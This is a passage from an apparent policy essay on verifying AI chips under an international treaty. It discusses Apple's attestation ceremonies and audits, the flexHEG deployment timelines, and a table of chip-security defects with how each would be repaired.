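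1. People from three separate Apple teams meet for a ceremony, which may cover thousands of nodes.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the software that automates the checks.
3. The software puts each node through five checks. It also compares the hashes of the node's running software with approved values in a public log.
4. If a node passes all five, the software prepares a signing request for an offline certification authority, which keeps its keys in HSMs.
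5. Further checks confirm that the HSMs have issued no certificates outside the ceremonies.

An auditor can have the software repeat one check on one node, or list the queries behind it and run them by hand. Apple automates the work on each node and uses witnesses only for the batch, which partly answers the objection that a ceremony is too slow for routine production. But the witnesses depend on the software, so the ceremony starts by checking its version.

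An accounting firm examined these controls and concluded that they were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Apple (2025) published an earlier audit for the year to July 2025. The auditors offer "reasonable assurance", a professional term for something less than a guarantee, and list well-equipped, persistent attackers among the inherent limits of such controls. They did not examine physical security at three companies that house some of the servers. Only Apple, members of its security research programme and its business customers may rely on the latest audit.

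Apple's process is good evidence that a company can image components, recheck servers on arrival and account for every certificate at scale, but it was never meant to settle a dispute between states. The three teams protect against a dishonest employee, but they all work for Apple, and one court order could reach all of them. Apple also designs the chips, writes the software and runs the certification authority. The outside observer can say whether Apple followed its procedure, but a rival government would want to choose its own observer.

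In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending the service to Google's data centres, where the service uses Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps a ledger of all the hardware in this fleet, and it can add entries but cannot remove them unnoticed. The attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent suppliers wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

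Both ideas could be useful in a treaty. Each party could use its own copy of such a ledger to detect an entry added after the official count. All the suppliers that Apple names are American, and two roots of trust would help more if they came from rival blocs. Apple also alone controls which software its devices trust, and a treaty would have to replace that with joint approval.

### What a rushed schedule puts at risk

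The proposed timetable is tight. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies plan to build many large data centres between 2025 and 2030 and may use them for years afterwards. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. The previous generation of chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

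Adding separate parts to existing chips would be faster, and new firmware faster still, though firmware would depend on the chip's existing protection. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie expect states to start with an interim standard based on current technology. They also warn that competition pushes chip companies to release products quickly and compromise on security testing. A treaty deadline could have the same effect.

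The flexHEG reports do not sort possible defects by how hard they are to repair. The documented failures suggest the following division.

| Defect discovered after shipment | What repairs it | Whether shipped chips can still provide evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable random number generator | New silicon | No, because somebody may be able to calculate their secrets |
| ROM flaw that exposes the device secret | New silicon | No, if the owner or anyone else could have used it |
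| Secret fuses without any write lock | New silicon | No, if an attacker can run code that reaches them |
| Lock or manufacturing mode left open | A fuse setting | Yes, if inspectors can show that nobody used the opening |
| Test key in a slot that the chip can revoke | A fuse setting | Yes, once inspectors have confirmed the revocation on each chip |
| Wrong serial numbers in certificates | A change in the factory process and new certificates | Yes, if a reliable list of public keys exists |
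| Copied issuer key | A new issuer key | Yes, if the parties recorded the genuine public keys before the theft |
| Copied device secrets | A change in the factory process, for future chips only | No |

Chips that can't provide attestation evidence still work as AI chips. Their owner loses nothing by keeping them, but the other parties have to monitor them with cameras and inspectors. An owner who wants to escape remote monitoring might welcome such a defect.

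A missing lock and an open lock look alike from outside, but an open lock can be fixed in an afternoon, while a missing one requires a new generation of chips. Shen and Qin could not tell which they had found in AMD's Milan processors. Reviewing the circuit description would answer that question before production, but the work is slow and a hurried programme is likely to postpone it.

States in a hurry should send the observers, record the public keys and count the chips first, even if the rest of the programme is unfinished, because nobody can go back and witness the generation of a device secret or count the chips that left a factory last year. If a factory makes a million chips a year and the observers arrive six months late, 500,000 chips will have secrets that no outsider saw being created. Some other checks, such as firmware review, can wait until after the chips ship without permanent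 harm, because the manufacturer can still issue a corrected version.

The harm from an early mistake would shrink as newer chips outnumbered the flawed ones. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips installed today would provide 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three. But a treaty that slowed this growth would leave the flawed chips with a large share of the world's computing power for much longer.
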